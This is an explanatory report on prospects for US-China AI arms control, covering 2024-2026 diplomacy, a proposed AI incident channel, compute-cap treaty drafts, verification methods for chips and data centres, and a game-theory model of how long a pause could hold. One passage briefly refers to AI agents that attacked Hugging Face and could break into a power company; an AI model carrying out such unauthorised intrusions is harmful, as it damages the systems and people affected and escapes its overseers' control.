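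The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their nuclear weapons after both had built large arsenals. A 1972 agreement froze the number of their long-range missile launchers, which satellites could count. It did not limit warheads, so both sides deployed missiles that carried several. The START treaty of 1991 limited warheads too and let inspectors visit missile bases. The last of these treaties, New START, expired in February 2026.

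*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2020), by the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, argues that the obstacle to arms control agreements is monitoring. Arming is expensive, so rivals should usually be able to find a deal that leaves both better off. But a country has to be open enough to prove that it is keeping its promise, and the same openness may show a rival where to strike or how weak the country is. A deal is possible only if a country can reveal enough to expose any cheating without endangering itself. Coe and Vaynman find this problem in Iraq's dealings with weapons inspectors after 1991, in the arms competition between the world wars and in the Cold War. By their estimate, these three cases account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries.

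Inspecting AI data centres is riskier than counting battleships, which told a navy's enemies little about how to sink them. Satellites can already see the buildings, but an inspector who wanted to know what the chips were doing would need to get close to the model, and could steal it or learn how to sabotage it. AI's military and civilian uses also look alike, and it is used throughout the economy. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later argued that limits are hardest to agree on when a technology meets both of these conditions.

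### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country was known to want a machine to make that decision, so they gave up little by agreeing, and the agreement included no way to verify compliance. But it was the first time the two leaders had ruled out a particular use of AI.

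The subject came up again in May 2026, when Trump visited Beijing. The Daily Signal's *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* reports that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, did not think the two sides would be having such discussions if China were ahead. He said the United States would put its own practices and values into the guardrails and then "roll those out to the world". The leader in a race might be expected to negotiate roughly this way, but the approach gives China little reason to sign an agreement.

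Bessent and China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, held a dialogue on AI in September during trade talks in New York, according to a Chinese state television report, 央视新闻's *商务部：中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话*. Both governments call it their first dialogue on AI, although their officials had discussed the subject in Geneva in 2024. Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails at the time.

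Trump and Xi met in Washington a few days later, and the results came out on 25 and 26 September. The table compares the American text, quoted in Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), with the Chinese text, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

| Point | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
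| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | "risks and benefits related to SI" | "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Warnings | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The White House added that both leaders had agreed to call AI in general "super intelligence", but the Chinese ministry kept using "AI". The two versions otherwise hardly differ, which makes a later dispute over what the leaders agreed less likely, but only because they agreed to so little. The reported terms contain no limit on training, chips or spending. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported that the two governments separately said they would speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces.

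On 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations, a non-profit in New York, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange "best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release" at their next summit, in Shenzhen. He also said the dialogue should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that nobody should have illusions about the countries' differences (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

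Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent told CNBC afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI, and that AI should not carry out major military actions on its own. This would go well beyond the 2024 promise on nuclear weapons, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. According to the Chinese account quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the countries should work together to "ensure that AI remains under human control". The Chinese foreign ministry mentioned no specific limits on military systems, according to *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* on the Czech site Centrum.cz. The American side hasn't explained whether a commander would have to approve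 each strike or only the operation as a whole.

The next day Trump said that he and Xi would do "some joint guardrails, the two of us". According to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), he did not explain what the guardrails would be or when the two governments would negotiate them. In the same appearance he promised to keep pushing for data centres in the United States.

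聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reported that the two sides had confirmed the dialogue's November meeting for the 27th, but it is not established whether the delegations met that day. The governments kept to their timetable if the conversation in Shenzhen counts as the promised exchange, but this is uncertain if the exchange had to be a working meeting led by He and Bessent. Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

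### What an incident channel can do

If AI agents like those that attacked Hugging Face broke into a Chinese power company, Chinese officials would see an intrusion from American computers and might take it for an act of war. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted by The Straits Times from the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warns that it is unclear how either government would convince the other that no deliberate attack was under way. A channel between the two governments would at least let Washington explain quickly and share technical details that might help stop the agents.

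VOA asked several specialists how it might work. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects one trigger would be an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. He said both governments would first have to require their companies to report serious incidents, then agree on a threshold for telling the other side. Chan suggested, as triggers, events that cause serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, said any incident involving the control of nuclear weapons should go quickly to the two leaders.

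A government can't warn the other side about an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI's alarm went off only after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, so a government that relied on the developer to tell it would have heard too late to prevent a misunderstanding. The other government also has to answer, and in February 2023 China's defence minister refused to take a call from his American counterpart after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. Triolo expects the AI channel to last only if both sides can protect the sensitive information they send through it, since a useful warning might reveal a weakness in a model or a network.

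The closest precedent is the hotline that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. It gave their leaders a way to prevent a misunderstanding from turning into a war, but their combined stock of nuclear warheads roughly doubled over the next 23 years. A similar channel for AI between the United States and China could reduce the danger of an accidental war while both countries went on building data centres as fast as they could. If it made the race feel safer, it might remove a reason to slow down, but that is a poor reason to leave the two governments unable to talk.

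Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who used to work for the US National Security Council, told a panel that the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow. China is close enough to the lead to believe it can catch up, which makes any agreement on AI harder. He still thought talks could help both governments understand the risks, which could matter a good deal if the race is a trust dilemma.

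### Europe, the United Nations and other countries

The European Union has no seat in the US-China dialogue, but it has helped write international rules elsewhere. In September 2024, the EU, the United States and Britain signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, a binding treaty on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention largely exempts national security and does not limit how powerful a model may be.

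Europe would have more influence over an agreement that restricted hardware, because nobody can make the most advanced chips without machines from the Dutch company ASML. A treaty that tracked new chips would need the cooperation of the Netherlands, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan. In principle, these countries could make their exports conditional on restraint by both the United States and China. They have not tried, and most of them depend on the United States for defence.

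The United Nations includes almost every country but has little power to compel them. In August 2025 the General Assembly set up a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence on non-military AI but does not prescribe policy. It could help governments agree on how large the danger is, which is very important in models of the race. In July 2025 China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization based in Shanghai. Beijing presents it as a way to share AI's benefits with developing countries, and it would also give China a larger role in writing the rules.

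China's foreign ministry said in September 2026 that the UN should have a central role and that China was also willing to keep talking to Washington, according to Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026). Trump is less willing to work through international bodies, and said during the Shenzhen summit that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation", VOA reported.

Other countries are making separate arrangements with China or the United States. In November, China and Australia agreed to set up a dialogue on AI safety, governance and use, according to 聯合新聞網's *大陸澳洲共建AI對話機制 將針對安全、治理和應用交換意見*. The United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通* that a Chinese spokeswoman, asked about that agreement, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles". Middle powers can use such forums to compare safety tests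 or report incidents, and the forums might lead to a larger agreement. But a coalition of countries without frontier developers cannot slow frontier development just by restraining itself.

### What a treaty would restrict

The most detailed proposals would limit the compute a developer may use to train a model. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) describes such a system and asks which events could make it impossible. He bases it on a draft agreement that Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Barnett also works, published in 2025. MIRI has long argued for stopping the development of superintelligence.

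Their draft would ban any training that takes more than 10²⁴ calculations. That is a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes a systemic risk, and Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 20 times as much to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. Countries would also have to move every cluster more powerful than 16 H100 chips into declared data centres, where monitors could check that nobody was using the chips for forbidden training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ calculations a second. At 40% of that speed, 16 of them would need

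10²⁴ / (16 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds,

or about five years, to reach the limit. A small company could therefore keep its chips without being able to train a forbidden model in a reasonable time.

The system concentrates on training because the use of a trained model is much harder to control. A developer may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train a frontier model, but anyone who obtains it can run it on a handful. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up only about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. Ordinary training also leaves many copies on different machines. Barnett concludes that a government could not prove to a rival that it had deleted every copy of a dangerous model, even if it had. He would therefore prevent anyone from training such models, but let businesses and the public keep using existing ones.

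New chips would go only to monitored sites, which is feasible as long as a few factories make nearly all of the chips. Barnett recommends controlling exports of chipmaking machines to keep production concentrated. But if Chan is right that such controls may speed up Chinese chipmaking, the policy could eventually create the second supply chain that Barnett wants to avoid.

The cap would not hold for long without limits on research. Barnett cites estimates that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for a given level of ability by a factor of 3 to 60 every year. A dangerous model that would take 100 times the permitted compute with today's methods would come under the cap in a little over four years at the slower rate, and in just over one at the faster. Developers might also learn to split one training run across many small, individually legal clusters. Governments would have to lower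 the cap repeatedly, and eventually search for very small groups of chips, unless they also restricted research on these methods.

The draft's limits on research may be the hardest part to accept. Physicists and chemists already work under some secrecy rules, but the draft would forbid civilian computer scientists to look for more efficient ways to train a general-purpose model. A government could keep track of the relevant researchers and interview them regularly. Barnett thinks relatively few people can advance the frontier, so a secret programme might attract attention by recruiting the best of them. Watching researchers would no longer reveal such a programme once AI could do the research itself. The limits would also do nothing about discoveries that companies have already made and kept private.

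Some proposals would continue development in a single international project. The Scher draft includes such a project, under global monitoring, among the conditions for ending the general restrictions. If the project's members shared the results equally, none would gain from beating the others. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, enmity would then be zero, and the leader would take every precaution.

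Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, notes that the project would be hard to set up, since it would need perhaps unprecedented cooperation and could become powerful relative to any single member. If a treaty required a certain country to join before the restrictions could end, that country could keep them in force by staying out. The Baruch Plan faced a similar problem because the Soviet Union did not trust an authority in which the United States and its friends had a majority.

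### How a treaty would end

A government is more likely to give something up if it knows when it can have it back. Finke surveyed arms-control and environmental treaties and found that none set criteria for deciding when the treaty had achieved its purpose. They mostly provide for a country that wants to leave early.

| Agreement | Length | Notice to leave | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a party left | Two years | Japan gave notice in 1934 |
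| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | Six months | The United States left in 2002 |
| START, 1991 | 15 years | Six months | Expired in 2009 |
| New START, 2010 | 10 years, with one extension of five | Three months | Russia suspended its participation in 2023, and the treaty expired in 2026 |
| Finke's proposal for AI | Five years, with an extension of two | Four months | |

Finke assumes that the NATO countries and China sign an agreement to cap training compute. During the first five years, a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the cap. These would have to cover rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption of society, and the signatories would have to approve them. If the signatories couldn't agree, they could extend the cap for two years or let it end.

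Each simpler rule that Finke considers has a flaw. If the cap ended on a fixed date, companies could spend the last year preparing to race again. A panel of experts could decide when AI was safe, but governments might not accept its judgement. A long period without accidents would be easy to observe, but it would be little evidence that more powerful models were safe, and somebody who wanted to keep the cap could cause an accident on purpose.

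Leaving the conditions until later would let the country most eager to race decide for everyone, because once the five years are over, it could resume racing just by rejecting every proposal and refusing the extension. Finke suggests that the approval of some of the signatories could be enough, but the United States and China would presumably both insist that theirs be required. Better algorithms could also undermine the agreement sooner. In the earlier example, even the slower rate of progress would bring the dangerous model under the cap within the five-year term.

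Finke bases the four months' notice on construction times. The fastest frontier data centre so far took around four months to build. If a country outside the agreement obtained enough chips to match the signatories and started building, a signatory that gave notice at once would be free to compete by the time the outsider was ready. Shorter notice makes it safer to join, because members can leave when they need to, but it also gives the others less time to react if a member leaves for worse reasons. By comparison, Japan had to give Britain and the United States two years' notice. Finke would leave out the withdrawal clause if no outsider had a realistic chance of building frontier AI.

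### Would the powers sign?

Chan considers an arms-control treaty on AI "very, very unlikely" any time soon, according to The Straits Times. Events in November support his view, as the United States tightened its rules on renting chips to Chinese companies in the same week that Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen.

Barnett accepts that leaders are unlikely to allow intrusive inspections today, but argues that they might change their minds if they came to see the alternative as a race to catastrophe. He points out that the United States and the Soviet Union opened their nuclear sites to each other despite deep distrust. That precedent is encouraging, but it came more than 40 years after the first atomic bomb, and AI companies hope to automate much of their research within a few years.

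The proposed cap would also restrict the United States more than China. It sets the same limit on each training run for everyone, so the United States could no longer use its greater computing power to train larger models than China can, though it would keep its advantage in serving customers. China might therefore like these terms better than the United States would. Japan accepted a smaller fleet in exchange for a promise about Pacific fortifications, and the United States would probably want something comparable, such as Chinese concessions on minerals or cyberattacks.

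Another objection is that the signatories might not keep the agreement. Finke assumes that they could not switch off each other's chips, so the main penalty for cheating would be a damaged reputation. That penalty seems weak when the prize could be dominance over every other country. Barnett expects the treaty to need a credible threat, including military force in extreme cases. He argues that leaders frightened enough to restrain their own companies would be frightened enough to act against a country that cheated. Some might be, but attacking a nuclear power is a much bigger step than accepting a limit at home.

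Negotiations could temporarily make the race worse. Barnett warns that countries expecting a ban might stockpile chips and hide them. Companies would have a similar reason to finish their largest training runs early. Negotiators could limit this by agreeing on a temporary freeze before settling the details.

Companies and their investors would resist, because they are building data centres on the expectation that models will keep improving. A treaty that ended that expectation would probably reduce investment a good deal, even though companies could still sell the use of existing models. They therefore have more to lose from stopping with each data centre they build. Barnett adds that hospitals, armies and ordinary users may come to depend on AI, which could turn the public against restraint, although job losses and misuse could push opinion the other way.

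He thinks governments should act early because several of these changes would be almost impossible to reverse. Nobody can take back a published model or an algorithm that thousands of people know. Refusals to allow inspections are easier to reverse, since leaders can be replaced or change their minds. Governments can keep the option of stopping AI development without deciding now whether to use it. They could require new chips to report their location, encourage small customers to rent computing power instead of buying chips, and pay for research into monitoring.

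Barnett also suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their main data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. The dialogue that Bessent and He lead would be an obvious place to start. Sharing the locations would reveal little, because satellites can already find most large sites. The capabilities of unreleased models are far more sensitive, and each government would want a way to verify the other's claims.

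## How an agreement could be checked and how long it could hold

Neither Washington nor Beijing is likely to hold back its AI companies for long on the strength of the other's word. Each would want evidence that the other was keeping an agreement, and enough warning to react if it was not. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, break the problem down into four things that a country must be able to prove:

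- Its declared computers did the work it says they did.
- That work kept to the rules.
- Those computers did no other large jobs.
- It has no large computers that it has not declared.

A country that wants to cheat will look for the check that is easiest to get around, so careful inspections of declared sites achieve little if the country can easily hide other sites.

The methods that Baker and colleagues describe are meant to catch projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. At the speed assumed earlier for the MIRI draft treaty, 3,000 H100s would do about 9 × 10²⁴ calculations in three months, nine times the draft's limit. A project could therefore break that limit and still be too small for these methods to catch reliably.

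Baker and colleagues group the methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle cover all four points by itself.

| Layer | How it works | Readiness | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Chips sign a record of the code and data they run | Limited versions exist | Skilled attackers can probably defeat current versions |
| Network taps | Added devices sample the data that passes between chips | Needs research | The best versions need redesigned hardware around the chips |
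| Sensors | Added devices measure power use, and trusted computers re-run parts of the declared work | Needs research | Too imprecise to catch small violations |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff can report violations safely | Could start soon | A small, loyal team may keep quiet |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and compare their answers | Could start soon | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Agencies use informants, intercepted messages and hacking | Already in use | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

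Several layers of verification would be much harder to defeat than one, partly because tampering with chips or sensors requires people who might disclose it.

### Counting chips and data centres

An agreement would start with declarations of who owns AI chips and where they are. Inspectors could compare these with the records of chip factories, server makers and shippers. This should work well for new chips because so few companies can make them. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, think inspectors could follow every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored site, and that governments could halt production if tracking failed. They consider only whether this is technically possible, not whether countries would agree to it.

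Chips already sold are a bigger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the company that owns them. It attributes another 1.1 million to China without naming an owner, and about 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or to owners it cannot identify. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of these, but that around a million would remain unaccounted for. Even a known owner may not reveal where its chips are.

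The United States already faces this problem in enforcing its export controls. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, assess ten methods that could be ready within about a year. They rate checks on shipping documents as the least effective way to locate chips, because companies can forge the documents. On-site inspections, in which an inspector compares the serial numbers of a random sample of chips with the exporter's records, are much better but slow, costly and intrusive.

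Even on-site inspectors can be fooled. In the Supermicro smuggling case, American prosecutors allege that the accused had already shipped the real servers to China and showed inspectors non-working copies with the right labels. One of the accused allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that inspectors test whether the equipment works and confirm in advance who will meet them. Video inspections would be cheaper but easier to stage.

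A chip could also report roughly where it is. A trusted server sends it a message and times the signed reply. Signals travel about 200 kilometres through optical fibre in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes no more than 10 milliseconds, the chip is within about 1,000 kilometres of the server. An owner can delay a reply but cannot make the signal travel faster, so a distant chip cannot easily appear to be nearby. Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective and not invasive, although nobody yet uses it to enforce export controls. It provides little information about chips in transit or in a warehouse, and it relies on the security of the chip that signs the reply.

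Their paper is about American checks on buyers abroad. Under a treaty, Chinese inspectors would also visit data centres in Virginia and Texas, and the inspectorate would need far more staff than the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do much of the work for the United States, but Beijing would be very unlikely to accept auditors Washington had chosen.

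### Finding undeclared sites

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can reliably find data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s. A site of that size usually needs large cooling towers or chillers, which look out of place on a fairly small building. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same kind of cooling as a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a shipping container.

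The 10,000 figure comes from a single open-source test of software that looks for data centres in satellite images. The software found every site above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four of the smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better, but nobody had tried to hide the sites in the sample. Koopmanschap and Barten think a country that actively concealed a site might hide even 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, although the upper end would be difficult.

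These sizes are large compared with the limits in some proposed treaties. At 40% of full speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the MIRI draft's limit in

10²⁴ / (10,000 × 0.4 × 10¹⁵) = 2.5 × 10⁵ seconds,

or about three days. A site with 1,000, which satellites would probably miss, would take about a month. That does not make the smaller site an immediate danger, because the limit is deliberately low. Repeating the training of GPT-4 would take it about 19 months. But as algorithms improve, a site of that size will be able to train more dangerous models. Koopmanschap and Barten therefore expect the search for hidden sites to fail before the tracking of new chips or the monitoring of declared ones does.

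Electricity records would help inspectors find data centres if power companies shared them. A data centre draws a steady load day and night, but so do smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 megawatts at 335 to 1,325 worldwide, few enough for inspectors to visit, and the number above 0.1 megawatts at 10,000 to 30,000.

Military sites could be the hardest issue to settle. Barnett points out that a government may refuse to let a rival's inspectors into a military data centre even if the centre contains nothing forbidden, and the rival would then have no way to be sure of that.

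### Checking what declared chips are doing

The country under inspection could keep inspectors from stealing its models by sending its data to a small group of computers that both sides have helped secure. The inspectors' tests would run there, and only a short result, such as "pass" or "fail", would leave. In a small trial of a similar idea, the UK's AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the non-profit OpenMined used security features in existing chips to run confidential safety tests.

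The trusted computers could repeat random parts of a declared training run and check whether the results nearly match. This would catch many false declarations, though a country might prepare fake results that survive a simple repetition. Power meters could help show whether the chips had done anything else. If a data centre used far more electricity than its declared work should need, inspectors would have reason to investigate. Baker and colleagues warn that such estimates have wide margins of error, and researchers still have to solve several problems before either method is dependable.

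Security features inside the chips could in theory give a more exact record, but past versions have often failed. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security chip with a high official certification. Intel counted 55 weaknesses found in 2024 across its own and AMD's related technologies. If existing AI chips proved too insecure, their owners might have to replace them. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. That is a little over half of what Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta invested in the third quarter of 2026, so the industry could afford it, but no company would volunteer to pay.

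*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes recording the traffic between a whole cluster of computers and the outside world. Inspectors would watch far fewer connections than if they monitored each chip, and the two countries would not need to agree on a processor that both trust. The recordings would be raw evidence for later tests of whether the declared work was genuine and allowed. They would reveal nothing about undeclared data centres.

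If none of these methods satisfied both sides, they could switch the chips off and let inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because the owners would lose all the income from serving customers.

### Detecting banned research

The MIRI draft's ban on research into more efficient training would need its own checks. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 measures that could help, but does not try to settle exactly which research a treaty should forbid.

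Research is harder to detect than training. Scher cites an analysis of the technical advances behind Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that researchers had developed about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. The MIRI draft would leave clusters of up to 16 H100s outside its monitored sites, so a small group could make useful discoveries on chips it was allowed to keep.

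It would have more trouble using those discoveries. Many ideas that work in small experiments fail at a larger scale, so researchers eventually need bigger computers, and the largest would be monitored. Scher suggests having software review the code of every large training run on those machines and flag methods that nobody had published or declared. This would keep the results of secret research off the most powerful machines, though it would not reveal the research itself.

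Inspectors would depend mainly on interviews and whistleblowers to find the research. Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers could be relevant to frontier AI, few enough to interview regularly. Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors to GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini, any of whom might report a violation. An American programme for reporting financial fraud gives whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. A treaty could also offer asylum to the whistleblower's family, which might matter more than money in a country that punishes disclosure severely.

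Inspectors could also work full-time inside AI companies, as they have at American nuclear power plants since 1978. But inspecting unexpected sites may be politically harder than a treaty's text suggests. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets any member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but none has ever done so.

Scher considers secret data centres the hardest problem, especially if AI takes over the research and a secret project needs little besides chips. He also warns that governments could misuse the same powers to spy on critics or suppress legitimate science. Such abuse could erode public support for a treaty, even in countries that had kept every promise.

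### Why the time to respond shrinks

Inspectors also have to find cheating early enough for the other country to react. In "Agreements Have a Clock", Gan shows why this may get harder the longer a pause lasts. The paper extends the takeoff model described earlier, with a follower six months behind the leader. In the modeled pause, both countries stop making their AI more capable but continue safety research and keep adding chips.

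If the follower secretly resumes development on the first day of the pause, it needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader. If it waits two years before cheating, it needs only 5.74 months. The capability gap is the same, but the follower now has 16 times as much compute, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. Its research speeds up only fourfold, since each additional chip adds less than the one before. Catch-up time falls only by about half, because the follower initially gets 81% of its progress by learning from the leader's existing work, and more chips do not speed up this learning.

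Gan then asks whether the two governments would still want the agreement. In the example, each expects these payoffs before paying for monitoring:

| What happens | Payoff |
|---|---|
| Both keep the agreement | 2.5 |
| Both race | 1.0 |
| It cheats and the rival does not respond | 3.2 |
| It waits while the rival races | 0.6 |

If the other country discovers the cheating in time, it resumes development too, and both get 1.0. Let p be the chance of timely discovery. Cheating does not pay if

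1.0p + 3.2(1 − p) ≤ 2.5

which means that p must be at least 32%. Monitoring is like a search that has the same small chance of success each month. If it would find cheating m times a month on average, the chance of finding it within w months is 1 − exp(−mw). A shorter w therefore requires a larger m, and Gan sets each country's cost at 27m. Neither will pay more than 1.5, the difference between keeping the agreement and racing.

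| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time in months | Monitoring cost for each country | Payoff after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 1.01 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

The cost reaches 1.5 after 18.9 months of the pause, when the catch-up time has fallen to 6.89 months. After that, the countries could still deter cheating, but the monitoring needed would cost each of them more than the agreement was worth, so each would do better by racing.

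The agreement lasts longer if it does more to prevent a disaster. If both countries also commit to the same amount of safety research and can verify it, cooperation in the example holds until month 25.5. Halving the cost of monitoring extends it to month 31.8. By then, so little of the planned 36-month pause is left that the leader would restart before a country that cheated could catch up, and the game no longer applies. If the cost of monitoring doubles instead, the countries never reach an agreement.

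### How much the dates depend on the assumptions

The example borrows its figures for the follower's lag and catch-up time, but Gan chose the payoffs and monitoring cost for illustration. The dates are therefore not forecasts of how long a treaty would last, and fairly small changes to the assumptions shift them considerably. If compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would end at month 10.9. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months, and no agreement would be possible at the original monitoring cost.

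The main example also may understate the risk of the leader cheating. Gan assumes that the follower would always have 12 months to respond. If growing compute shortens that time too, and a secret advance equal to the first 12 months of full-speed progress would be decisive, cooperation ends at month 12.4.

A 32% chance of discovery may be enough to deter a government that calculates the way Gan assumes, but it would not reassure a nervous rival, because a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three. Even if both sides spent the full 1.5 on monitoring from the first day, the chance of discovering cheating in time would be only 49%. Governments that insisted on better odds would need much cheaper monitoring or a larger gain from cooperating.

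It is also uncertain whether being overtaken for a while would matter much. In Gan's model, a follower that cheats from the start passes the paused leader, but the leader restarts on schedule and still completes the takeoff first. How soon the leader is overtaken therefore matters only if a temporary lead lets a country gain something lasting, for example through a successful attack. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons is a reason to doubt that a temporary lead would do this.

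Gan's model may overestimate how fast a secret project could advance. It assumes that the cheating country would progress as fast as it does in its normal programme, with the same growth in compute. If inspectors had counted the chips and were monitoring them, a secret project would have to rely on the ones they had missed. It would then progress more slowly and leave the other country more time to respond. For the same reason, that time would shrink more slowly under a treaty that limited the production of new chips, and it would stop shrinking if compute stopped growing altogether.

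The most serious omission, by contrast, makes an agreement look easier to reach. Gan counts only the resources that monitoring uses and leaves out Coe and Vaynman's point that openness can show a rival where to strike. A government would also weigh that danger when deciding whether to agree. Since doubling the monitoring cost is enough to prevent an agreement in the example, security fears could also prevent one, even if the equipment were cheap. The confidential tests that Baker and colleagues describe could therefore matter as much for reaching an agreement as for policing it.

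Gan also assumes that every finding is true and public. Real inspectors would raise some false alarms, and a government might not want to reveal how it had learned of a violation. But the model covers only one round of decisions, and countries that expected to renew an agreement many times would have more to lose by cheating once.

### Responding to cheating

In Gan's game, a country responds to cheating by resuming development. This threat is credible in the main example because a country that restarts gets 1.0, while one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. But restarting also brings back the danger that led to the pause. Under the takeoff model's risks, where an immediate race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe, the leader would rather let the follower cheat than race against it. The leader's threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made a race less dangerous,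 and cooperation lasts from month 6.1 to month 10.4. Barnett expects fear of AI to make leaders act against a cheat, but that fear could also make them hesitate to restart development.

A limited restart would be more credible. In Gan's takeoff model, a leader that acted before being overtaken could stay ahead by putting just under 1% of its compute into capability research, because the follower's research is much slower. Its lead would be very small, and this would not work against an equally strong rival. Still, a treaty could allow each side a small, defined response to a violation, so that discovering one would not have to end the agreement.

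Baker and colleagues list other responses, from sanctions and export controls to cyberattacks and military strikes. Stopping chip exports would do little against a secret project that already had its chips and needed only six months. Cutting off rented compute or shared AI services would take effect at once, but would hurt only a country that depended on them. Force could work faster than export controls, but it would carry the same risk of war as the threats of sabotage discussed earlier.

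Most evidence will be less clear than the findings in Gan's model. A strange power reading could come from a broken meter, and a company might break the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest first asking for an explanation, then demanding a closer inspection, then having the suspect computers temporarily switched off. They also suggest requiring governments to report violations on their own territory. A government that promptly reported a violation would be easier to believe if it denied ordering the violation.

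Each of these steps takes time that the other country may not have. In Gan's example, cooperation ends in month 14.8 instead of month 18.9 if there is a one-month delay between discovery and restart, and in month 10.9 if the delay is two months. Negotiators could save some of that time by setting deadlines for explanations and inspections in advance and agreeing to treat a refusal as a violation. They could also shorten the deadlines as the pause went on.
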